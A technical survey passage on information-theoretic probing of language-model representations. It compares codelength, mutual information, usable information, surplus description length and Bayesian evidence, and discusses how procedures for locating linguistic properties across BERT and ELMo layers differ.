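Researchers now commonly use codelength to study when a model learns something, because accuracy is often near its ceiling early in training. *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* (Gjinika, Arici and colleagues, 2024) applies the online code to three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each model has 154 versions saved at different points in training. The probe receives the average of a sentence's token vectors and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the sentence is grammatical or whether it is a joke.

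One task is to spot errors in sentences with phrases joined by "and". After 512 training steps, or about one billion of the eventual 300 billion tokens, a probe on the last layer of the 160-million-parameter model was already 95.25 per cent accurate. Judging by accuracy alone, learning would have seemed nearly complete. But compression was only 3.77, and Gjinika and colleagues conclude that the model had not yet fully learned the property. Most of the gain in compression also came early, within the first 41 billion tokens, so using compression instead of accuracy changes the broader conclusion less.

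In the finished model, the layers averaged 97.55 per cent accuracy on this task, while their compression ranged from 2.1 to 10. The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks. The paper gives the standard deviation of accuracy as 0.02, which must mean two percentage points rather than 0.02 points, because a single sentence out of 4,000 changes accuracy by 0.025 points. The range in compression amounts to at most about 1,500 bits. The first of the growing portions has only four sentences, and 150 confident mistakes by the early probes, at ten bits each, would account for the whole range.

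Late in training, after about 150 to 180 billion tokens, compression also fell in the last layer of the two smaller models on every task but one. It did not fall in this way in the largest model. Gjinika and colleagues suspect that the last layer specialises in predicting text and loses other information. They don't report accuracy over the same period, so it is unclear whether accuracy also fell.

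Their comparison between tasks is harder to interpret. Spotting verbs that can't take an object had lower compression than most other tasks, which they plausibly attribute to its smaller dataset of 2,000 sentences instead of 4,000. For example, if a probe needs 300 bits to learn a task and 0.05 bits per label after that, compression is 5 with 2,000 labels and 8 with 4,000, even though the property is equally easy to extract.

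*Subspace Chronicles* (2023) follows nine linguistic tasks across two million training steps and five random initialisations. It uses information-theoretic probes to find the part of the vector space each task relies on and tracks how these parts shift and overlap. Accuracy could not measure this, because two tasks can have the same accuracy whether or not they use the same directions in the vectors.

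### Judging explanations of a model's answers

Sun and colleagues used codelength to compare four ways of highlighting influential input words, on five models from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B. Their probe uses five word scores to predict whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. They also computed normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the answer's source that these scores remove. They added codelength because mutual information does not penalise complexity and can overfit.

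Codelength and accuracy showed similar trends, perhaps because a probe with five inputs has little room to memorise. When the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned, the best method replaced one word at a time and recorded the change in the answer's score. It removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty. A method based on the attention head that most favoured the answer removed about 16.5 per cent, and two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention weights, removed about 9 per cent. A separate measure, based on how highly each method ranks the words of the supplied text, gave similar results.

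### Word vectors, sounds and fine-tuning

Codelength and accuracy diverged more clearly in a small study of context-free word vectors. In *EigenNoise*, Heidenreich and Williams (2022) computed vectors from each word's frequency rank alone. They compared these with random vectors and with GloVe, a standard set of vectors trained on a large corpus. They ran the probes once with the vectors frozen and once with the vectors free to change during training.

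With trainable vectors, the codelength of the formula-based set fell by more than half and approached GloVe's, while that of the random set barely fell. But when the probe saw ten words on each side, training the random vectors raised their part-of-speech accuracy from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, close to the formula-based vectors' 89.6 per cent. Final accuracy doesn't reflect that the random vectors became useful only after many examples. Heidenreich and Williams describe the codelengths only in words, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

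Other studies use codelength to make comparisons fairer. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression instead of accuracy for features of speech sounds, to compare languages with different sets of sounds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses codelength because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. Results from the ten probe settings tested on ELMo support this reason when codelengths are used for ranking, but the codelengths themselves can vary when a probe is too narrow for its task.

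Donoway and colleagues extend the online code from probes to fine-tuning, which updates the language model itself. The online code suits large models because it needs only the losses on new examples, not a distribution over all the weights.

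## What a codelength does and does not measure

With the variational code, the part-of-speech tags take 85 kilobits at ELMo's layer 1 and 103 at layer 2. Information theory defines exactly how much information vectors contain about labels, and under a mild assumption that amount is the same at both layers. The 18-kilobit difference must therefore measure something other than the amount of information about the tags.

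### Mutual information and the case for the best probe

The mutual information between labels T and representations R is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels. H(T | R), the conditional entropy, is the average number of bits per label that someone would still need if they knew the vector and the true probability of each label given that vector. In the toy corpus with four tags, H(T) is 1.75 bits. If H(T | R) is 0.25 bits, the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 bits.

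Nobody knows the true probabilities p, so a researcher uses a probe's probabilities q instead. On new text, the probe's average loss is

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is never negative, so subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the best-performing probe available, however large it is. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe that has learned the task well gives a more accurate estimate of the mutual information.

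They then use the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that applying a function f to R can't add information about T:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

A transformer computes every layer from the sentence with a fixed function, so no layer can hold more information about a label than the sentence does. The paper also assumes that no two words in context get exactly the same vector, which is plausible because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. Each contextual vector then identifies its sentence and its position, so it holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, so mutual information can't distinguish BERT from an untrained copy of it.

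Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in 11 languages. As a control, they replaced each BERT vector with a fastText vector, a context-free word vector built partly from pieces of the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. BERT gave more information than fastText about part of speech in only five languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu), and the largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. It gave more information about dependency labels in all 11 languages, by at most 12 per cent.

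That percentage is a share of the labels' total entropy, which makes the gain look small. The English dependency labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. A probe on fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and a probe on BERT leaves 0.45, so switching from fastText to BERT removes more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that, in Turkish, BERT vectors carry 0.13 bits less information about part of speech than fastText vectors. BERT vectors can't actually carry less, because each one identifies the word and so, in principle, its fastText vector too. The probes hadn't learned enough from 37,769 training words to make full use of BERT's vectors. The researchers give this explanation and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Although they searched for the best possible probe, their estimates partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

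*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* defends Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the equations above:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

In the toy corpus, a loss of 0.5 bits could come from vectors with 1.25 bits of information and a perfect probe, or from vectors with 1.45 bits and a probe whose errors add 0.2 bits. We can't tell from the loss alone how much of it is due to the representation and how much to the probe.

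The paper's figures don't support its claim that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information gain agree closely as ways of choosing a probe. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

### How mutual information limits compression

Codelength and mutual information are linked by an inequality that Voita and Titov include in their paper. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected codelength per label can't be lower than the conditional entropy, so

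H(T) − L/n ≤ I(T; R)

where L is the expected codelength of n labels. The left side is the saving over a code that uses only the class frequencies. Vectors without information about the labels can't produce a saving, but vectors with plenty of information can still produce a long code if the probe is expensive to learn or describe. A short code is therefore evidence of information, while a long code is not evidence that information is missing.

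The codelength splits into two parts:

L = n H(T | R) + excess

The excess over the conditional entropy consists of the bits needed to learn or describe the probe and the bits added by its remaining errors. The tags take about 0.09 bits each at ELMo's layer 1 and about 0.11 at layer 2, so the conditional entropy at layer 1 is at most about 0.09 bits per tag. If every contextual vector identifies its sentence, the conditional entropy is the same at both layers, and the 18-kilobit difference between their codelengths is all excess. Layer 0 lacks context, so its longer code reflects missing information as well as any difference in excess.

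Two contextual layers can contain the same information and still differ in how much work a probe needs to extract it. Measuring that work with a codelength is a good answer to the objection that probing is pointless because the sentence already contains all the information. But the amount of work also depends on the probe and the number of labels, so a codelength isn't a property of the representation alone.

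### The loss-data curve

To show how dataset size matters, *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples, a plot it calls the loss-data curve. The usual score of a trained probe is its loss at one point on this curve, the full dataset size n. Accuracy is also measured at n, but in a different unit. The online codelength is the area under the curve from 0 to n. Mutual information depends on the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe.

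The loss curves for two representations can cross, since a probe may learn quickly from one but stop improving early, and learn more slowly from the other but end up with a lower loss. Which representation ranks higher can then depend on the training set size n, whether they are compared by final loss or by codelength. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on parity.

Each input is a string of 100 random bits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit, which is the label flipped 10 per cent of the time.

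A probe given the noisy bit can reach 90 per cent accuracy almost immediately, but it can never do better. Encoding each label takes −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits on average. Learning how reliable the bit is adds a few bits in total at the start.

With the raw string, the learner has to find the rule, a list of 100 unknown zeros and ones. Each labelled example gives one linear equation in these unknowns. Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the earlier equations don't determine it, because 0 and 1 are then equally likely, and no bits if they do. After 100 independent equations, which take about 102 random examples on average, Gaussian elimination recovers the rule exactly. Later labels add no bits, so the total stays at 100 bits.

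| Labels sent | Noisy bit, total bits | Raw string, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 |
| 100 | 47 | 99 |
| 213 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 |

The noisy bit has the shorter code until about 100/0.469 ≈ 213 examples, after which the raw string does. The raw string has the lower final loss much sooner, soon after 100 examples, when its loss falls to zero. At 150 examples, the raw string is therefore already the better choice for labelling more strings, although its code is still longer. Mutual information is higher for the raw string at every dataset size, at 1 bit compared with 0.53 for the noisy bit.

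The total of 100 bits also holds only for a learner that solves linear equations. A neural probe trained by gradient descent would probably still predict at chance after many thousands of examples, so the noisy bit would continue to have the shorter codelength far beyond 213 labels.

The representation with the shortest code can also change as the dataset grows when the data are real. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of images of handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, the shortest code came from an eight-number summary produced by a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. With 31,936 images, features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a code less than half as long as the summary's, and the summary had the highest loss of the three.

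Computing the online code already involves training the probes needed to draw the curve, so researchers can publish the loss for each portion alongside the total codelength without extra computation. Readers can then check whether two layers' curves cross and whether the layers' ranking was still changing at the last portion.

### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the target loss instead of the dataset size. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, and a probe counts as having solved the task when its loss on new examples is at most ε. Let L(i) be the expected loss after training on i examples. The surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε:

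SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

The ε sample complexity is the number of examples at which the curve reaches that line:

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Once the dataset is large enough for the curve to reach the line, more data changes neither number. If ε equals the final loss on new examples, the surplus matches the model cost that Donoway and colleagues compute.

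For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues used the same part-of-speech task and probe as Voita and Titov, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1. A "greater than" sign marks a lower bound, which the method returns when the probe hasn't reached that tolerance.

| Training labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Final loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
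| 461 | Surplus description length | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 461 | ε sample complexity | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | Final loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus description length | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | ε sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels, 12 per cent shorter than layer 1's, but by far the longest with 474,838 labels. A researcher with only the small dataset could have concluded that context makes parts of speech harder to extract. The new measures support only the safer conclusion that no layer has reached the tolerance yet. This risk matters for edge probing because some of its datasets have only a few thousand labels.

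The new measures also have drawbacks. The first is that their rankings depend on the choice of ε, though no longer on n. In the parity example, the noisy bit ranks higher at a tolerance of 0.5 bits, because it reaches that tolerance after a few examples while the raw string takes about 100. At a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string ranks higher, because the noisy bit never gets below 0.47.

This is still an improvement when there is a real requirement, such as 95 per cent accuracy for a tagger. Without one, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. That makes sense for choosing features for a product, but there is no natural threshold for "good enough" when asking what a language model represents.

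The estimates also need a lot of data. The paper's guarantee assumes that the loss never rises with more training data and never exceeds 1 per example. Under these assumptions, with up to 1,000 training examples, estimating the surplus to within 10 units with 95 per cent confidence would take about 53,000 separate datasets, or 53 million labels. This is a worst-case bound. In their experiments, Whitney and colleagues resampled a single dataset with four or eight random seeds. Their formal algorithm also accepts an estimate as complete only if the final loss is at most half of ε. Layer 1's final loss of 0.08 would fail that test, so its surplus of 2,765 is less certain than it appears in the table.

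The sample complexities are also coarse, because Whitney and colleagues tested a limited number of dataset sizes and reported the first one at which the loss fell below ε. For layer 2, this happened only at the largest size, so the true crossing lies between the two largest sizes. The twofold gap between layers 1 and 2 may be partly due to the spacing between sizes.

Researchers also disagree about whether the surplus is finite. Whitney and colleagues first define it relative to the lowest possible loss and describe it as bounded. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) shows that this version goes to infinity as the dataset grows if the probe's weights are continuous. For a simple model with k parameters, the excess loss after i examples shrinks roughly like k/(2i) nats, and the sum of 1/i grows without limit. The version with a tolerance avoids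 the problem as long as ε is strictly above the loss that the probe approaches, because the probe's loss then falls to ε after a finite number of examples. The raw string in the parity example has a finite surplus even with ε = 0, because only finitely many rules are possible.

### The choice of prior

The variational codelength changes with the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes.

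The problem can also arise by accident. Under a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 takes 1.2 bits. Dividing every vector by five leaves the information in it unchanged, but a linear probe then needs weights five times as large to produce the same output. The corresponding weight, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.5, takes 20.5 bits. Training would find a compromise that takes fewer bits, but the codelength would still change. Vectors from different layers can differ in size, so it makes sense to rescale each layer to zero mean and unit variance before fitting the probes, as Whitney and colleagues did for the digits. The log-uniform prior avoids this problem because it treats all scales alike.

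The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's initial weights, learning rate and stopping rule have a similar effect because they make some solutions easier to reach than others.

Recent theory offers two ways to make the prior less arbitrary. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function. The paper defines a universal code, whose prior gives every computable prediction rule a description about as short as its shortest program. On any dataset, such a code is at most a constant number of bits longer than any other code that sends a rule and then the labels. Codelengths under two different universal priors therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, regardless of the amount of data.

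This guarantee helps little with small datasets, because the constant in the theorem can be large. On relation classification, the codelengths for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differ by only 200 to 400 bits, and a constant of that size could reverse their order. A strictly universal code also needs unlimited computing resources, and the paper's transformer codes approach it only as the models grow.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, take the prior from the network's own design. Their code gives a short description to a prediction rule if a large region of the weight space produces nearly the same predictions, since the weights then need little precision. They prove that, compared with a code based on the true distribution, the excess length grows as

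λ log n

plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. If every one of a model's k parameters matters, λ equals k/2, which gives the classical formula. If some are redundant, λ is smaller. For three example models with two parameters each, λ is 1, 1/2 and 1/4. With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is 20, 10 or 5 bits. This gives a precise reason why counting a probe's weights can greatly overstate its complexity.

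Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). But they tested whole language models rather than probes, and estimates of λ are sensitive to their settings. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which may not hold for a small probe. Estimating λ is not yet a practical substitute for the priors that probing studies use.

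### The optimiser, the probe family and the labels

A measured codelength is the length that training found, which may be far above the minimum. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* gives an extreme example, in which a transformer has to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The paper compares hand-built weights with weights trained from a random start, using the same variational objective for both.

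| Starting weights | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 870 | 0 | 100% |
| Random | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |

Both models classified the training strings perfectly, but the one optimised from a random start needed over 3,000 times as many bits. In a simpler network, the paper traced a similar failure partly to the adaptive prior, which had collapsed into a single peak instead of forming several narrow ones. A small probe is probably much easier to optimise than a transformer, but some of the difference between two layers' codelengths may still reflect how well training went on each. This is another reason to compare several seeds and learning rates.

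The codelength also depends on the family of probes. Probes from a small family cannot learn complex rules, and a fixed family may suit some representations better than others. Whitney and colleagues accept that their measures depend on the probing algorithm and suggest combining several algorithms, for example by switching between them as the data grows.

The label set also affects the result. Merging adjectives and adverbs in the toy corpus lowers the entropy of the tags from 1.75 to 1.5 bits without changing the vectors. The compression score depends on the nominal number of labels too. Suppose a probe needs 0.3 bits per label. With four labels, the uniform code takes 2 bits per label, so compression is 2/0.3 = 6.7. If the annotation scheme includes four more labels that never occur in the corpus, the uniform code rises to 3 bits and compression to 10, although nothing has become easier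 to extract. Codelengths are therefore safest for comparing representations on the same labelled examples. A higher compression score on one task than on another doesn't establish that the model represents the first property more clearly.

### Usable information

Other researchers have tried to define ease of extraction without a codelength. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore restrict the predictor to a family V, such as all linear probes:

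I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family V can achieve with the vectors, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without them. The difference between the two is the usable information, which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a later layer can contain more usable information than an earlier one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparing representations and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

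In the parity example, if the hidden rule selects at least two positions, a linear probe on the raw string can do no better than guessing, because no weighted sum of the bits helps to predict the label. For linear probes, the raw string therefore has 0 bits of usable information and the noisy bit has 0.53. Mutual information ranks them the other way around. The definition of usable information explicitly includes the probe family, but not the number of examples needed to find the best probe in it. Codelength does depend on that number, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions when labels are scarce.

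### Trading accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* scores accuracy and complexity separately. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both scores. These probes form a Pareto frontier, and the area under it, the hypervolume, summarises how good the trade-off is. Their complexity measures include the share of randomly shuffled training labels that a probe can memorise and, for linear probes, the nuclear norm, which measures the overall size of the weight matrix.

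"Pareto Probing" argues that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone. Maximising accuracy turns probing into ordinary system building. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 in a position unique to each word type, because even a very simple probe can look up a word's usual tag from it. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at predicting part of speech at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm.

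Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the task and recommend full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the word each word depends on. In English, the hypervolume for parsing was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

A frontier gives more information than a codelength, which counts one bit of model description the same as one bit of label loss. But a frontier requires many more probes (the experiments used 50 for each combination of language, representation and task), and its shape still depends on how the researcher measures complexity.

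### Information as a function of the data seen

Pimentel and Cotterell start from how much a learner has already seen. Their Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in loss on a new label that the vectors provide to a learner with a given prior and N training examples:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Here d_N is the training data, and both terms are cross-entropies measured against the true distribution. Plotted against N, this quantity is essentially the loss-data curve flipped vertically, with prediction from class frequencies as the baseline. In their set-up it starts at zero. With unlimited data it approaches the mutual information if the probe can express the true distribution, and the usable information of the probe family otherwise, whereas codelength keeps growing with the dataset.

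Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information can be negative. On English dependency labels with very little training data, a probe using vectors from BERT or two related models predicted worse than class frequencies alone did, because it overfitted the vectors' many dimensions. FastText vectors already improved predictions with the same amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell also dispute the claim that probing needs harder tasks, since their curves of information against training-set size show clear differences between representations on part of speech when labels are scarce. Such a curve is more informative than a single total for a researcher who wants to know when a representation becomes useful. The curve still depends on the prior, however, and the experiments approximate the Bayesian learner with one trained set of weights.

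### Model evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, ask how much a representation helps a learner to prefer the right rule. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe specification P gives to all the labels before training, averaged over its prior on the weights:

p(labels | vectors, P) = ∫ p(labels | vectors, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

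The negative base-2 logarithm of the labels' probability, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights, is a codelength, and the variational codelength for the same probe and prior can't be shorter. This averaged probability is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels well, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible labellings.

Immer and colleagues differ from Voita and Titov mainly in choosing the best probe separately for each representation, from linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers. This seems fairer than using one probe for all representations, provided the candidate probes are the same for each. On the word-level and dependency tasks, most representations other than the random vectors did best with a nonlinear probe, so a linear probe isn't automatically the right test of how easily information can be extracted. Linear probes on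 BERT could also overfit when the penalty on large weights was too weak.

Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pretrained ones. This test is weaker than it sounds, because one set of random vectors was drawn afresh for every token and so contained no information, and the other identified only the word. Neither came from an untrained network, the difficult baseline in Zhang and Bowman's experiments. Among the pretrained vectors, fastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish, perhaps because Turkish words contain long chains of suffixes and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words. BERT was better for dependency labels in every language.

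## Comparing the layers of a transformer

ELMo has only two contextual layers, so Voita and Titov could list a codelength for each. BERT-large has 24 layers and some current models have 80, so researchers usually want a shorter summary, such as the depth at which a property becomes easy to extract. They use three procedures to get one, which often give different depths for the same model and task because they measure different things.

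### Mixing weights, cumulative scores and layer profiles

Scalar mixing trains a single probe on a weighted sum of all the layers. If h_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ and the model has M layers above layer 0, the probe's input is

m = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_ℓ, where s = softmax(a)

Training adjusts one number a_ℓ per layer and an overall scale γ, along with the probe's own weights. The softmax makes the mixing weights s_ℓ positive and makes them sum to one. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by s:

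centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ

It describes which layers a probe draws on when it can use all of them at once.

Cumulative scoring trains M + 1 probes. Probe ℓ receives a learned mixture of layers 0 to ℓ only, and the gain at layer ℓ is the improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier:

Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, with both sums running from 1 to M

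The expected layer is the average depth at which the probe gains something it couldn't get from the layers below.

A layer profile plots accuracy or compression against depth, using probes that are each trained on a single layer. It shows how easily the labels can be extracted from each layer, whether or not the information was already available in an earlier one.

| Procedure | Probe's input | Question it answers |
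|---|---|---|
| Scalar mixing | All layers together | Which layers does the probe draw on? |
| Cumulative scoring | Layers 0 to ℓ | Where does new information become available? |
| Layer profile | Layer ℓ alone | Where is the property easiest to extract? |

Suppose a three-layer model has cumulative scores of 80, 88, 92 and 92 for layers 0 to 3. The gains are 8, 4 and 0, so the expected layer is (1·8 + 2·4 + 3·0)/12 = 1.33. If the mixing weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the centre of gravity is 2.2. Both numbers can be right because layer 3, though it adds nothing to the score, may hold the information in a form that the probe can use more easily.

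The expected layer can be misleading when scores fall. In principle, a probe with access to more layers should never do worse, but with limited data and imperfect training it sometimes does. If the score rises by 8 at layer 1 and by 2 at layer 4, then falls by 1 at layer 12, the expected layer is (1×8 + 4×2 − 12×1)/9 = 0.44, which is below the first layer that improved the score. It therefore helps to check the individual gains before quoting the average.

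### The order of tasks in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied scalar mixing and cumulative scoring to the edge probing tasks. The title refers to older language-processing software, which worked in stages: a tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser used the tags to build a tree, and later programs used the tree to find semantic roles and coreference. BERT has no such stages built in, but the tasks followed a similar order from the earlier to the later layers of BERT-large: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.

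The two procedures agree much less about depth than about order. For many tasks, most of the gains in cumulative score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess many labels long before the model has resolved the difficult cases. Depending on the procedure, it could therefore be fair to say that the same model has parts of speech in layer 3 or in layer 12, so a claim about where BERT stores a property means little unless it names the procedure.

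They also measured how concentrated the weights are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over layers. The divergence is zero if every layer has the same weight and log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits if one of the 25 layers has all of it. Syntactic tasks had fairly concentrated weights, while those for proto-roles and relation classification were close to uniform. The divergence is needed to tell whether a centre of gravity near 12 means that the information is in the middle of the model or spread evenly, because uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 also have a centre of 12.

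The average order doesn't hold for every sentence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick followed the cumulative probes' predictions layer by layer in the 12-layer BERT-base. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" is slang for beating a team heavily. The early probes labelled "toronto" as a place. Its predicted semantic role had settled as Arg1, the one who is beaten, by layers 2 to 3, and its entity label changed from place to organisation, meaning the team, over layers 3 to 7. The role therefore came before the correct entity type, the reverse of the average order.

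The poster for the same work gives a second example, in which the corrections do follow the classical order. In the sentence "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of an organisation. The tag for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, its entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the agent role became a candidate in layers 6 to 9.

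These examples are suggestive, but the probe at each layer is a separately trained classifier. A change of label between layers 3 and 7 means that the vectors there gave the probes better evidence for "organisation", not that BERT itself first classified Toronto as a city and then revised the label. We also can't estimate from two hand-picked sentences how often such changes occur.

The task order was similar in BERT-base and BERT-large, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe a stretching effect, in which a task's weights are at about the same relative depth in both models. Relative depth therefore seems better than layer number for comparing layers across models, at least when the two models were trained with the same method.

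### Other BERTs and other measures

Support from other languages is mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) describes probing a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT for four tasks on six datasets. Both models roughly repeated the order found in English, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, even though the two models have the same design.

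Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that anyone who thinks of a model as a pipeline should care about where information first emerges and not how long later layers pass it on. They train a probe on layer ℓ joined to the layer below it, and subtract the accuracy of a probe on the lower layer alone:

gain_ℓ = Acc([h_ℓ; h_ℓ₋₁]) − Acc(h_ℓ₋₁)

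Joining the layers keeps a layer from being penalised for losing old information while it adds new information. The method then sets negative gains to zero and divides each gain by the sum of the positive ones to give each layer a share of the total. This removes the problem with negative numbers in the expected layer. However, if one layer loses some information and the next recovers it through attention, the recovered information counts as new. Cumulative scoring would not count it, because its probe still has access to all the earlier layers.

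Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, with 1,000 training sentences per language and ten random seeds. They used two pairs of tasks. In the first pair, one task is to predict the part of speech of words that have their most frequent tag, and the other is to do the same for words that have a different tag. In the second pair, one task is to find the position of a word's grammatical head, and the other is to find the position of the head's own head. They expected the second task in each pair to come later in the model. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

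| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tag | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Unusual tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Head | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Head's head | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Accuracy peaks in the expected order, but the largest gains all come in the first few layers, and for tags the order reverses. Layers 1 to 3 contribute about three quarters of the total gain for both kinds of tag. This is plausibly because an unusual tag usually needs some context, which attention supplies from layer 1 onwards, while layer 0 already predicts the usual tags well, so later layers can add little for them.

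Individual models also vary a lot around these averages. Accuracy on unusual tags peaks at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. The peak for the head's head comes after the peak for the head in three models, at the same layer in three, and before it in the Swedish one. I would put more weight on this spread than on the averages, because the models have the same number of layers and nearly the same design. A task order measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

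In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) built a probe called GridLoc that accounts for token position, training round and random seed as well as layer. They found regularities stronger than the one with layer depth, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works. The tasks also differ in how much context they need and in how annotators defined their labels, which could produce some of the order in which tasks appear across the layers, even without a pipeline in the model.

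### Vector length and mixing weights

Mixing weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors, because the probe receives the products s_ℓ h_ℓ. Suppose two layers are equally useful, but the vectors of layer 0 are a tenth as long as those of layer 1. Equal contributions then require weights of 10/11 and 1/11, which put the centre of gravity at 0.09. It would be 0.5 if the vectors were equally long.

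In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) measured the lengths of the vectors of 500 tokens at every layer of BERT and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled orders. BERT's vectors had similar lengths at every layer, but XLNet's were far shorter in the embedding layer (layer 0) than in the others. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the layer's large weight merely compensates for its short vectors.

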